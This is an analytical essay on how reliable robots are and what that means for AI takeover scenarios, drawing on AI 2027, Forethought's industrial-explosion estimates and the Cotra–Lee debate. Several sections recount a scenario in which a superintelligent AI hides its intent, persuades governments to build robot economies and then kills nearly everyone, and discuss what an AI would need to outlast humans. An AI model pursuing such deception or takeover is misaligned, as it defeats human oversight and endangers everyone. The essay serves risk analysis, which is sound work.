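# Robot reliability and AI takeover scenarios: how dependable robots are now, and what imperfect early deployments show

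## What takeover scenarios ask of robots, and how reliability is measured

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. People who study the risks of advanced AI write these scenarios to work out which steps a takeover would need and where someone could interrupt it. Many of them end with humanity dead or powerless. But AI systems run on chips in data centres, and the chips need electricity, cooling and, after some years, replacement. People do most of the physical work of providing these. If people are dead or pushed aside, something else has to repair power plants, run mines and make chips, and in many scenarios robots do this work.

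A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, argues that in today's economy an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. Power stations need staff and spare parts. Graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, last about five to seven years by the post's estimate, and a few firms in different parts of the world make the replacements, using know-how that is largely unwritten. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the problem but not remove it, because an AI would still have to learn particular skills, such as running a chip factory, and practising them is hard to hide. One reader objected that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial workarounds. That objection is fair, but any workaround that relies on robots depends on how often they break and what it takes to get them working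 again.

### Upkeep, expansion and force

In a takeover scenario, robots may have to maintain existing systems, expand production, or use force. The reliability requirements differ considerably between these tasks.

AI systems shut down without maintenance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, starts from this point in a January 2026 post. She defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, plus the machines that sustain them, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power supply, the buildings and each other. A single robot could fail often, provided that the fleet as a whole repaired things at least as fast as they broke. A type of fault that no robot can fix is far more dangerous, because no humans would be left to fix it and such faults would accumulate. Some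 repairs are also more urgent than others. A data centre stops as soon as its backup power runs out, while robots would have years to replace ageing chips.

Expansion requires more chips, power and robots. Cotra's list of tasks runs from mining high-purity quartz, through making and etching silicon wafers, to building new data centres and power sources. Breakdowns in this work mostly slow growth, so a fleet of mediocre machines could still expand. But the fleet will shrink unless a robot does more work over its life than it takes to build and repair it.

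Reliability probably matters least for the use of force, at least in short bursts. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes armed machines ranging from ground vehicles with guns to quadcopters that fly into their targets, and concludes from the war in Ukraine that cheap, quickly bought robots are valuable. A drone that flies only once needs no repair schedule, and sending more drones can make up for failures. If five drones each have a 50 per cent chance of working and fail independently, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one works. Failures are not independent under radio jamming, however, because it can stop every remotely controlled machine in an area at once, and the review lists the reliability of highly autonomous systems among the open questions. Guarding a mine or holding a city for months would also require more reliability than a raid, because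 the robots would have to keep working.

Robots need not do all of this in a takeover scenario. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did key physical tasks.

### Measures of reliability

A robot's success rate at a task, such as moving boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, is the share of attempts it completes correctly. That number means little unless "correctly" is defined. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands. In one, success meant holding an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to wash a cup. It can perform every motion properly and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness must be checked separately.

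The intervention rate is how often a person must step in, per hour, per mile or per task. If a robot drops a box and then picks it up again, the drop may count against its success rate but not as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by Tommoro Robotics, counts an intervention whenever the robot overruns its time limit or an operator stops it, and divides the length of the run by the number of interventions to get a mean time between them. A low intervention rate can mean that a robot isn't getting help it needs, which Gao and colleagues warn can make it less safe or leave the job unfinished.

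Breakdowns need separate measures. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time from one failure to the next, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get the machine working again. Availability is the share of scheduled time in which a machine is able to work, and the engineering association IEEE gives the usual formula for it:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

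A robot with a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100 hours and a repair time of four hours has an availability of 100/104, or about 96 per cent. MTBF is an average, and if failures occur at random at a constant rate, about 37 per cent of such robots run for 100 hours without one. A robot that freezes every six minutes and needs a 15-second restart also has an availability of 96 per cent, but someone has to stay near it all day to restart it.

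The repair time in the formula leaves out much of the time that real machines spend idle. *Availability* (Adams, 2016), a short NASA guide, separates a design's inherent availability, which assumes ideal support, from operational availability, which also counts scheduled maintenance and delays for parts and administration. If the spare part for the 100-hour robot takes a further 20 hours to arrive, availability falls to about 81 per cent. An AI system that had lost the world's parts suppliers would have to plan around the operational figure. Software faults can also idle robots. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) explains that Agility Robotics, which supplies warehouses with humanoids (robots with a body plan like a human's), runs the software that manages them in Amazon's cloud. A fault in that system could stop robots that are in working order.

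### Four illustrations

The four calculations below use invented inputs. They are illustrations of how the measures behave, and none is a result from a real robot.

Suppose a job has 50 steps, every step must succeed, and the steps fail independently. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 61 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), which is not the survey of the same title by Gao and colleagues, reports 36 per cent for the same calculation at 98 per cent per step.

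This is too pessimistic about a robot that can notice its mistakes. If the 99 per cent robot gets one retry at each step, its success rate per step rises to 99.99 per cent, and its success rate for the whole job rises to 99.5 per cent. A retry helps only if the robot detects the failure and the failure has broken nothing, which is often true of a missed grasp but seldom of a dropped silicon wafer. Retries also take time, and *Physical AI* cautions that a system can eventually succeed and still produce little usable work per hour.

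A robot that performs one action a minute performs 480 actions in an eight-hour shift. At a 99 per cent success rate, it fails about five times a shift, and fewer than one shift in a hundred passes without a failure. At 99.99 per cent, it fails about once in 21 shifts. A visitor who watched either robot for ten minutes would probably see no failures.

| Success rate per action (illustrative) | Chance that a 50-step job succeeds | Failures in a 480-action shift |
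|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 9.6 |
| 99% | 61% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.48 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.048 |

The third illustration is a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 20 hours a day with an MTBF of 100 hours. The fleet would average 200 failures a day (20,000 operating hours divided by 100). At four labour hours per repair, that makes 800 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 100 technicians on eight-hour days. Ten million such robots would need a million technicians, or robots able to do technicians' work.

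In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee grants that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid robots could tolerate weekly breakdowns, because it could constantly repair or replace them. But he thinks sustaining a whole society under AI direction would take tens of millions of people, and with that many robots in their place, whether the arrangement worked would depend on the cost of repairs.

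Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is close to 3/p. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 4,700 trials. At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours. If each trial is a repair job that takes a day, they would take one robot more than eight years.

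### What trials and videos can establish

Published experiments often rest on far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot software, runs each task ten times per system. With ten runs, the 95 per cent margin of error on one task is about 30 percentage points either way for a success rate near 50 per cent, and 19 points for a rate near 90 per cent. *RoboLab* therefore recommends at least 100 runs before drawing conclusions about a single task. Even twenty successes in twenty trials are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a robot that fails about one time in seven. Readers often cannot calculate the margin of error themselves, because Abuelsamen found a trial count behind the success rate in only 70 of the 113 papers, though the survey may have missed some.

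The calculations also assume that trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial tasks, has robots do jobs in sequence, each starting from whatever state the previous one left behind. Counting those jobs as separate observations understates the uncertainty. The changes that build up from one job to the next can also cause failures. In early experiments for *Habilis-β*, models with high single-trial success rates deteriorated rapidly when they had to repeat a task. The finished system still needed help about every 137 seconds when it ran on a humanoid doing logistics work for an hour.

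A demonstration video contains less information than even a small trial. It shows one attempt and leaves out how many came before. If a robot succeeds at a job one time in ten, its makers have an 88 per cent chance of filming at least one success in twenty attempts. The viewer usually cannot tell who arranged the objects, or whether a person off camera is controlling the robot (teleoperation). A two-minute clip also ends long before a robot with an MTBF of 100 hours is likely to fail, and repair time cannot be measured if nothing breaks. Viewers therefore cannot calculate the robot's success rate, intervention rate, MTBF, MTTR or availability from the clip.

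If the footage is honest, a demonstration video can show that a robot is physically able to do a task, which is useful to know when people thought the task impossible. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes capability from reliability. Learned robot behaviours can already be complex and dexterous, but in real use they face open-ended variation, conditions that differ from their training, and errors that compound.

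### The cost of downtime, and intermediate deployment

Industry surveys probably give the right order of magnitude for the cost of unplanned downtime, but their exact amounts are not reliable. Siemens' *The True Cost of Downtime 2024* (2024) puts the cost of an hour at $2.3 million for a large car plant and $36,000 for a maker of everyday consumer goods. It reports that the average plant has 25 stoppages a month and takes 81 minutes to recover from one, up from 49 minutes five years earlier. The figures come from 181 online interviews with staff at large industrial firms, and Siemens has an interest in making downtime look expensive because it sells software that predicts breakdowns. The averages are also slightly inconsistent, since 25 stoppages of 81 minutes come to about 34 hours a month, while the report gives 27. ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour*, a larger survey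 of 3,600 decision-makers, also comes from an interested party, since ABB sells motors and drives. Most respondents put the cost between $10,000 and $500,000 an hour, and 44 per cent reported equipment stoppages at least monthly.

As another illustration, suppose the 99 per cent robot from the shift example worked on such a line, and each of its five failures stopped the whole line for five minutes. The car plant would lose nearly $1 million per shift and the consumer-goods plant about $15,000. Universal Robots' *Humanoids or purpose-built robots* calls a system that fails once in a hundred cycles non-deployable in manufacturing. The company sells purpose-built robot arms, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its verdict is reasonable wherever one machine can stop all the others.

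Part of the cost of downtime is lost sales, wages for idle workers and contract penalties. These would matter little to an AI that had already taken over, though lost output still would. Before any takeover, these financial costs affect which robots firms buy and where they put them. Lee observes that for most factory tasks, a simpler, more durable robot is better than a humanoid, with a person there to set the box of parts beside it.

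That arrangement is an intermediate deployment, in which robots do real work before they can do it without people, for example with supervision, remote help or a restricted area. An everyday example is Starship's sidewalk robot, which Lee went to see at George Mason University. It is a box on wheels that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. A late sandwich does little harm, the campus limits where the robot has to go, and people maintain the machines. The robot's delivery record therefore depends partly on the campus and the maintenance staff, and doesn't show how well the robot would work without them.

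## The view that robots will follow quickly once AI is capable enough

Starship's robots depend on people who repair them and choose easy places for them to work. Some forecasters expect robots to stop needing this kind of help within a few years of AI systems surpassing human researchers. They think such systems would design better robots, quickly learn to control them, and organise their mass production.

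### The robot storyline of *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and splits into two endings in late 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing its Chinese rival and nearly everyone dies in 2030. In the other, it slows down to make its AI safer.

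In the racing ending, robots play almost no part until AI is superintelligent. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines superintelligent AI as much better than the best human at every cognitive task. By December 2027, OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-5, far surpasses human AI researchers, and senior officials rely on its advice. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues have it wait because, at this point, it cares more about being sure of success than about acting quickly.

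In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 persuades the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. To arm themselves faster, both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most regulation and an AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories to its designs. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. They estimate that this robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, but it grows faster because it can buy what it lacks from the human economy.

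In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor, which both governments accept as a guarantee of peace. More zones open around the world. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. The joint AI builds around human settlements for about three months. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

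The AI kills people only when machines can replace them. The AI Futures Project states in a summary that the attack comes once there are enough robots, so the AI never has to rely on its early robots alone. About two years pass between the first zones and the attack, and for much of that time people can do whatever the robots can't. The scenario therefore includes an intermediate deployment, though a very short one.

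In the slowdown ending, American factories are making about a million cars a month in February 2028. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, starts buying a tenth of the factories and converting them, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. Planners expect a million a month by the middle of the year. At one robot per car, that would take the equivalent of every car factory in the country, and its feasibility depends on supply chains as well as assembly lines. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that no past conversion went this fast, but they argue that superintelligences would talk each worker through each step while tracking every supplier's deliveries. As a precedent, they cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt".

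The scenario's million robots a month include humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment. According to a note, many of them cannot move about and are better described as new machine tools. This makes the number easier to believe than a million humanoids would be. It also helps with reliability, since a machine bolted to the floor cannot fall over and usually has a narrower job. But the scenario still requires some very capable general-purpose robots. By May 2028, the new ones match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement and can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Large AIs in data centres control them over the internet, and if the connection fails, a smaller AI on board can still manage most simple jobs.

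### Where the doubling time comes from

The reasoning in Appendix Q of the scenario starts with the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a conversion about five times as fast, managed by a million superintelligences, and call this a reasonable but very uncertain guess. The converted factories make robots, which help build better factories, which make better robots. The materials come from human mines at first, but by the time the robot economy is as large as the human one, it has built enough mining machines and solar panels to supply itself.

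Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate the speed of this loop in the appendix by looking at how fast other things grow. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, and a few countries have doubled theirs in under ten. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Tesla's Shanghai plant produces about 750,000 cars a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The plant's weight seems to be unknown, so they estimate it from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has about 60 per cent of the plant's floor area. Scaling up by area gives roughly 590,000 tons, which is probably too high, since a skyscraper needs stronger supports. On these figures, the plant would make its own weight in cars in under five months. They conclude that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year, as long as it did not run out of raw materials.

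Kokotajlo and colleagues think the doubling time could later fall much further. Many plants and insects double in weeks, and algae can double in hours. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that if grass can double every few weeks on sun and a little water, a collection of machines could in principle do the same. The scenario assumes much slower doubling than that of algae, with economic growth speeding up by a factor of about 30 over a few years.

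The car-factory comparison is weak evidence for a doubling time of a year. A car plant uses steel, glass, battery cells and chips made in other plants, and an economy that reproduced itself would have to duplicate those plants too, along with the mines and power stations that supply them. Including their weight would lengthen the estimate, perhaps by a lot. The comparison with grass shows that physics permits fast doubling, but it is little help in estimating how soon engineers could achieve it. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, likening their position to that of the steam engine's inventors trying to guess how long a modern car factory would take to make its own weight in cars. For a fuller treatment that they basically agree with, they refer readers to the discussion of an "industrial explosion" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse,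 2025).

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates the doubling time from prices instead of weights, which is an improvement because a machine's price reflects its whole supply chain. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, labels the piece a rough research note in which it has less confidence than usual.

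Davidson and Hadshar expect growth in robots to start later than growth in AI capabilities and to be slower at first. Office work leaves documents and recordings that can serve as training data, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Software is also much easier to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but building millions of humanoids, even of a perfect design, would take years. Davidson and Hadshar's timeline looks slower than the one in *AI 2027*, and one reader of their note estimated it was two to four times slower.

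The note divides the process into three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output about tenfold.
- Factories run by AI replace human physical labour. No single robot copies itself. Instead, a network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and the network as a whole can reproduce. Many of the early robots may be humanoids, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but specialised designs would probably take over later.
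- Very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows (nanotechnology). Small things take less time to build, so these machines could multiply much faster.

The shift from human labour to autonomous factories would be gradual. People would keep tasks where they had a strong comparative advantage until robots became better at everything.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate a doubling time on the order of a year at the start of the autonomous stage, assuming current physical technology and unlimited cheap AI labour to run it. By comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

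One of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations estimates how quickly industry could double its own stock of buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. (The note gives both figures in billions of dollars where it must mean trillions, but the error doesn't affect the ratio.) They concede that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that the calculation leaves out labour costs. They think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for the labour costs, and that superhuman management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

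They also work out how long a robot would take to pay for itself. Suppose humanoids cost $100,000 each and could do any physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at the level of the most productive people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building new factories in weeks and recovering their cost in months instead of the usual decade or so. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would take over the design and management work that people now do. They give this method less weight than the calculation from manufacturing data.

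The estimate of "about a year" is loose, and the note's appendix ends by putting the initial doubling time at "a few years". Going from, say, one million robots to 100 million takes between six and seven doublings, which would take nearly seven years if the number doubled every year and about 20 years if it doubled every three.

The growth rate would probably rise, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on this effect for robots. Judging by other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, there would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. If it halved only after every five doublings, there would be about 45 times as many.

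Some readers thought the pace estimated in the note was too slow. Davidson and Hadshar cite fruit flies and rats to argue that doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, and treat this as a limit. One reader objected that these animals show only what evolution happened to find, and that a superintelligence could probably design something faster. That seems right, but it concerns the eventual speed, not the first few years. Other readers asked why a superintelligence would bother with large robots if it could develop nanotechnology in a single laboratory. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this possibility, and if it came true, the reliability of ordinary robots would hardly matter. Nobody has much evidence about how quickly it could happen. Still others thought the estimated pace was too fast, and one objected that energy and raw materials would become far more expensive as soon as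 robot factories needed large amounts of them.

### Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra forecasts when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep running and multiplying without people. An extinction scenario depends more directly on that date than on the number of robots that factories make.

Self-sufficiency depends on what people have handed over to AI systems as well as on what those systems could do. For example, an AI might be able to run power stations through robots while people still do that work. If the people died, the AI might not build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable.

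In January 2026, she wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. The industry sells little that is tightly regulated, it welcomes new technology, and AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could enter that business itself.

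In her debate with Lee, Cotra leans towards blaming robots' "brains" more than their bodies for how little use humanoids are today, and she thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Her argument for the capabilities rests largely on this view. Lee, who expects self-sufficient AI to take about 50 years, thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. If Cotra is right, better AI would make robots more useful even without better hands and motors. She expects physical skills to develop as language skills did, when training on a very broad mix of text improved coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

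Lee also pointed to the unwritten know-how of people who work in chip factories. Cotra replied that companies would have a financial reason to train AI systems on that work, since chipmakers already struggle to meet demand. She added that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Learning this way is plausible while people keep everything else running. After a takeover, it would be riskier, because a mistake could damage a machine that nothing else could repair or replace.

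A later post by Cotra in Planned Obsolescence breaks the path into smaller steps. She imagines removing all the people from a sector of the economy and asks how much output would fall. Farm output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle. It would probably also fall by well over 90 per cent if people farmed without machines, so the two losses need not add up to 100 per cent. She applies three levels of automation to both AI research and AI production, by which she means everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants.

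| Level | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI systems make at least some progress without people | Machines produce at least some output without people |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people | Losing the AI systems would cut output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Progress would be faster without people | Output would be higher without people |

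Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years, though she would not be completely shocked to learn that it already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later. Millions of AIs would then be doing AI research, compared with thousands of people today, and she thinks the resulting acceleration would lead to supremacy within another year.

AI production comes later in her account because it depends on what the automated researchers invent. She expects them to produce AI systems that can learn a new skill from a tiny fraction of the data current systems need. Those skills would include controlling robots, mining, electrical engineering and chip-making. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country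 would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

AI production could reach adequacy without AI being self-sufficient, because machines break down. If people disappeared, the remaining machines might keep making some chips while power plants and robots broke down faster than they could be repaired. Output would be above zero at first, which is enough for adequacy, but the AI population would shrink and eventually die out.

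### The shared premise about reliability

Kokotajlo, Cotra, and Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought all assume that sufficiently intelligent AI would quickly make robots reliable. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligences would learn to operate robots "incredibly fast", because by definition they would need no more data than a person does. He expects building the robots to be more of a bottleneck than controlling them. Cotra also expects better learning to solve most of the reliability problem. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate assumes the problem is already solved, since it starts when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

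Their arithmetic also assumes that robots work day and night, which requires an availability close to 100 per cent. If each $100,000 robot were available only half the time, it would do $120,000 of work a year and take ten months to pay for itself instead of five. Neither calculation subtracts robots that wear out. For example, a fleet might double every year if its robots lasted forever. If they instead failed permanently at a constant rate, the fleet would take about three and a half years to double with an average robot lifespan of two years, and would shrink with an average lifespan of one year.

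The premise is most convincing for mistakes in perception and control, such as missed grasps. Robots can share what they learn and practise in parallel, so a thousand of them could finish 3,000 day-long repair trials in three days. A superintelligence would presumably also need fewer trials, because it could run better simulations and learn more from each failure. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their robot designers would need some real-world experiments.

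Failures caused by slow wear are harder to find quickly. If a joint tends to fail after three years of use, testing a thousand of them at once will not make any of them fail sooner. Engineers can speed up ageing by running parts hotter or under heavier loads, and a superintelligence might predict some failures from physics alone. But a stress test reveals only the kinds of failure that the stress causes. In *AI 2027*, the oldest of the new robots are about two years old when the AI kills the people who helped to build them. If a common fault took three years to appear, the AI would have to fix it without human help. It might well be able to, given how much industry it controls by that point, but nothing in the scenario makes that certain.

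### How the forecasts have changed

*AI 2027* shows roughly the course of events that its authors thought most likely, but their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were somewhat later, as a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland explains. In the scenario, AI that can do the work of the best human programmers arrives in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) includes three overall forecasts from April 2025 for the same milestone, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

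Since then the authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. By the September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. One reason was a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools sped them up. In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), only some of the model's inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

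The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project judged in its review of the first quarter of 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, was growing faster than before. He was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the task length AI systems would have to reach before coding was fully automated.

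These gradings and revisions mainly concern software. If automated coding comes a year late, the robots in the scenario will probably come at least a year late too. But evidence about coding cannot show whether robot production would reach a million a month within about a year of superintelligence, as the scenario assumes. Reaching that rate could take much longer even if every software forecast proved correct.

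People can check at least one of the scenario's claims about robots sooner. According to a note in the slowdown ending, several technology companies, including Tesla, will have produced large fleets of robots and the factories to make them by 2027, and the AI will use data from those fleets to design its own machines. Rising sales of humanoids would not be enough to confirm this because, as Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out, the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. To test her own view, Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make each year. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot path to self-sufficient AI to take longer.

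## The view that dependable robots will take decades

Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. In his debate with Cotra, he put his median at 50 years and the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20 per cent, though he admitted that it was hard to put numbers on this. His forecast is largely an intuition from years of reporting on driverless cars and delivery robots, which kept taking longer than he expected. After visiting Starship, he wrote that sidewalk robots seemed about to be everywhere, but six years later they were not.

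Lee's doubts are mainly about robot hardware. According to Cotra, he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he thinks it wouldn't have enough good robot bodies.

### From a prototype to a durable machine

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He doesn't think anyone has built that prototype yet. An early one might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions.

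By these estimates, most of the delay comes before mass production. Subtracting the 10 to 20 years for mass production from Lee's median of 50 leaves roughly 30 to 40 years for inventing the prototype, though medians don't subtract exactly. If AI designed a good body quickly, most of the 50 years would disappear.

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend once factories were making good robots and doubling output every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows. But he said that repairs were a separate problem, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be worth buying.

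Some faults also appear only after robots have been at work for a while. Understanding AI (2026), an article by another writer in Lee's newsletter, describes one at Agility Robotics. A few of the company's humanoids began to fall over when they crouched, but worked normally once they stood up again. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault took thousands of steps to appear, but a robot taking one step a second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. If walking alone caused the fault, harder testing might have caught it earlier. The article concludes that humanoids will need many years, and maybe decades, to overcome problems with handling objects, learning new tasks, safety and cost.

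### The last few per cent

Lee expects simple machines paired with human helpers to spread beyond factories, for example as self-driving trucks that people unload. Specialised machines would do 95 to 99 per cent of a typical job, and firms would then expand by adding both machines and helpers.

Suppose a factory employs 100 people and machines take over 99 per cent of their work, leaving one person. If the owner then builds 100 such factories, they employ 100 people in total, and all the factories stop if those people leave.

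Firms may have little reason to automate the last 1 per cent of the work, because a machine for it would save only one wage per factory, which might not cover the cost of developing it. An AI that wanted to do without people could pay for such machines at a loss, but it would need money and factories first. In earlier replies to readers of Understanding AI, Lee argued that a rogue AI could not easily build up physical capacity in secret, because large factories need permits and workers would notice what they were making. This objection is weaker against *AI 2027*, in which governments ask the AI to build the factories.

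The remaining tasks are also scattered. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 sites each need half an hour of human work a day. If the sites were all in one place, 625 people working eight-hour days could do the work, but sites spread around the world could need 10,000 people, most of them idle for most of the day. The same problem would apply to robots, which is a reason to want general-purpose ones that could do other jobs on the site.

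Lee counts the tasks of a whole modern civilisation, but AI systems wouldn't need food, clothes or hospitals. They could also abandon awkward mines and design new sites around the robots they had. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. So some tasks are in the last few per cent only because people built today's workplaces for human hands.

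Lee also applies the argument to accuracy. He recalls that ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard. Reaching 99.99 per cent means making a hundredth as many errors. The errors that remain tend to come from rare situations, so engineers have fewer examples to learn from as the software improves.

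### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without them. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. Lee expects the whole economy to depend on such knowledge, so AI systems might have capable robots and still not know how to run the factories. He says he doesn't know the chip industry well enough to hold a strong view, and his estimate of decades is a guess.

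Cotra's first reply is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and is rewarded for doing it well. She assumes that chipmakers will record what their staff do, or let AI systems practise on very expensive machines. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review expects the speed of progress in robotics to depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data, and data on tacit skills is scarce almost by definition.

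Cotra's reply also depends on automation being profitable. Lee was unsure that it would be. He thinks factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those workers might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the shortage was of experts, whose knowledge is the hardest part to transfer. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, added that companies have less incentive to train AI on the many obscure products that chip factories depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle them.

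The training would also have to finish before the people were gone. In Lee's thought experiment they vanish overnight, but an AI that could choose when to act would presumably wait. The AI in *AI 2027* first directs human workers for about two years, and would see a lot of their work. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a sudden takeover than to one that follows years of AI-directed human labour.

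Cotra's second reply, that a general enough AI could teach itself the work, requires the AI to learn faster than people do. The rest of humanity in Lee's thought experiment includes millions of engineers with the same textbooks, and he still thinks they might need decades. AI systems would have to learn from far fewer attempts, or make many more attempts at once and share the results. They would also have to wait for some results, since a wafer spends weeks in a chip factory before anyone can test the finished chips.

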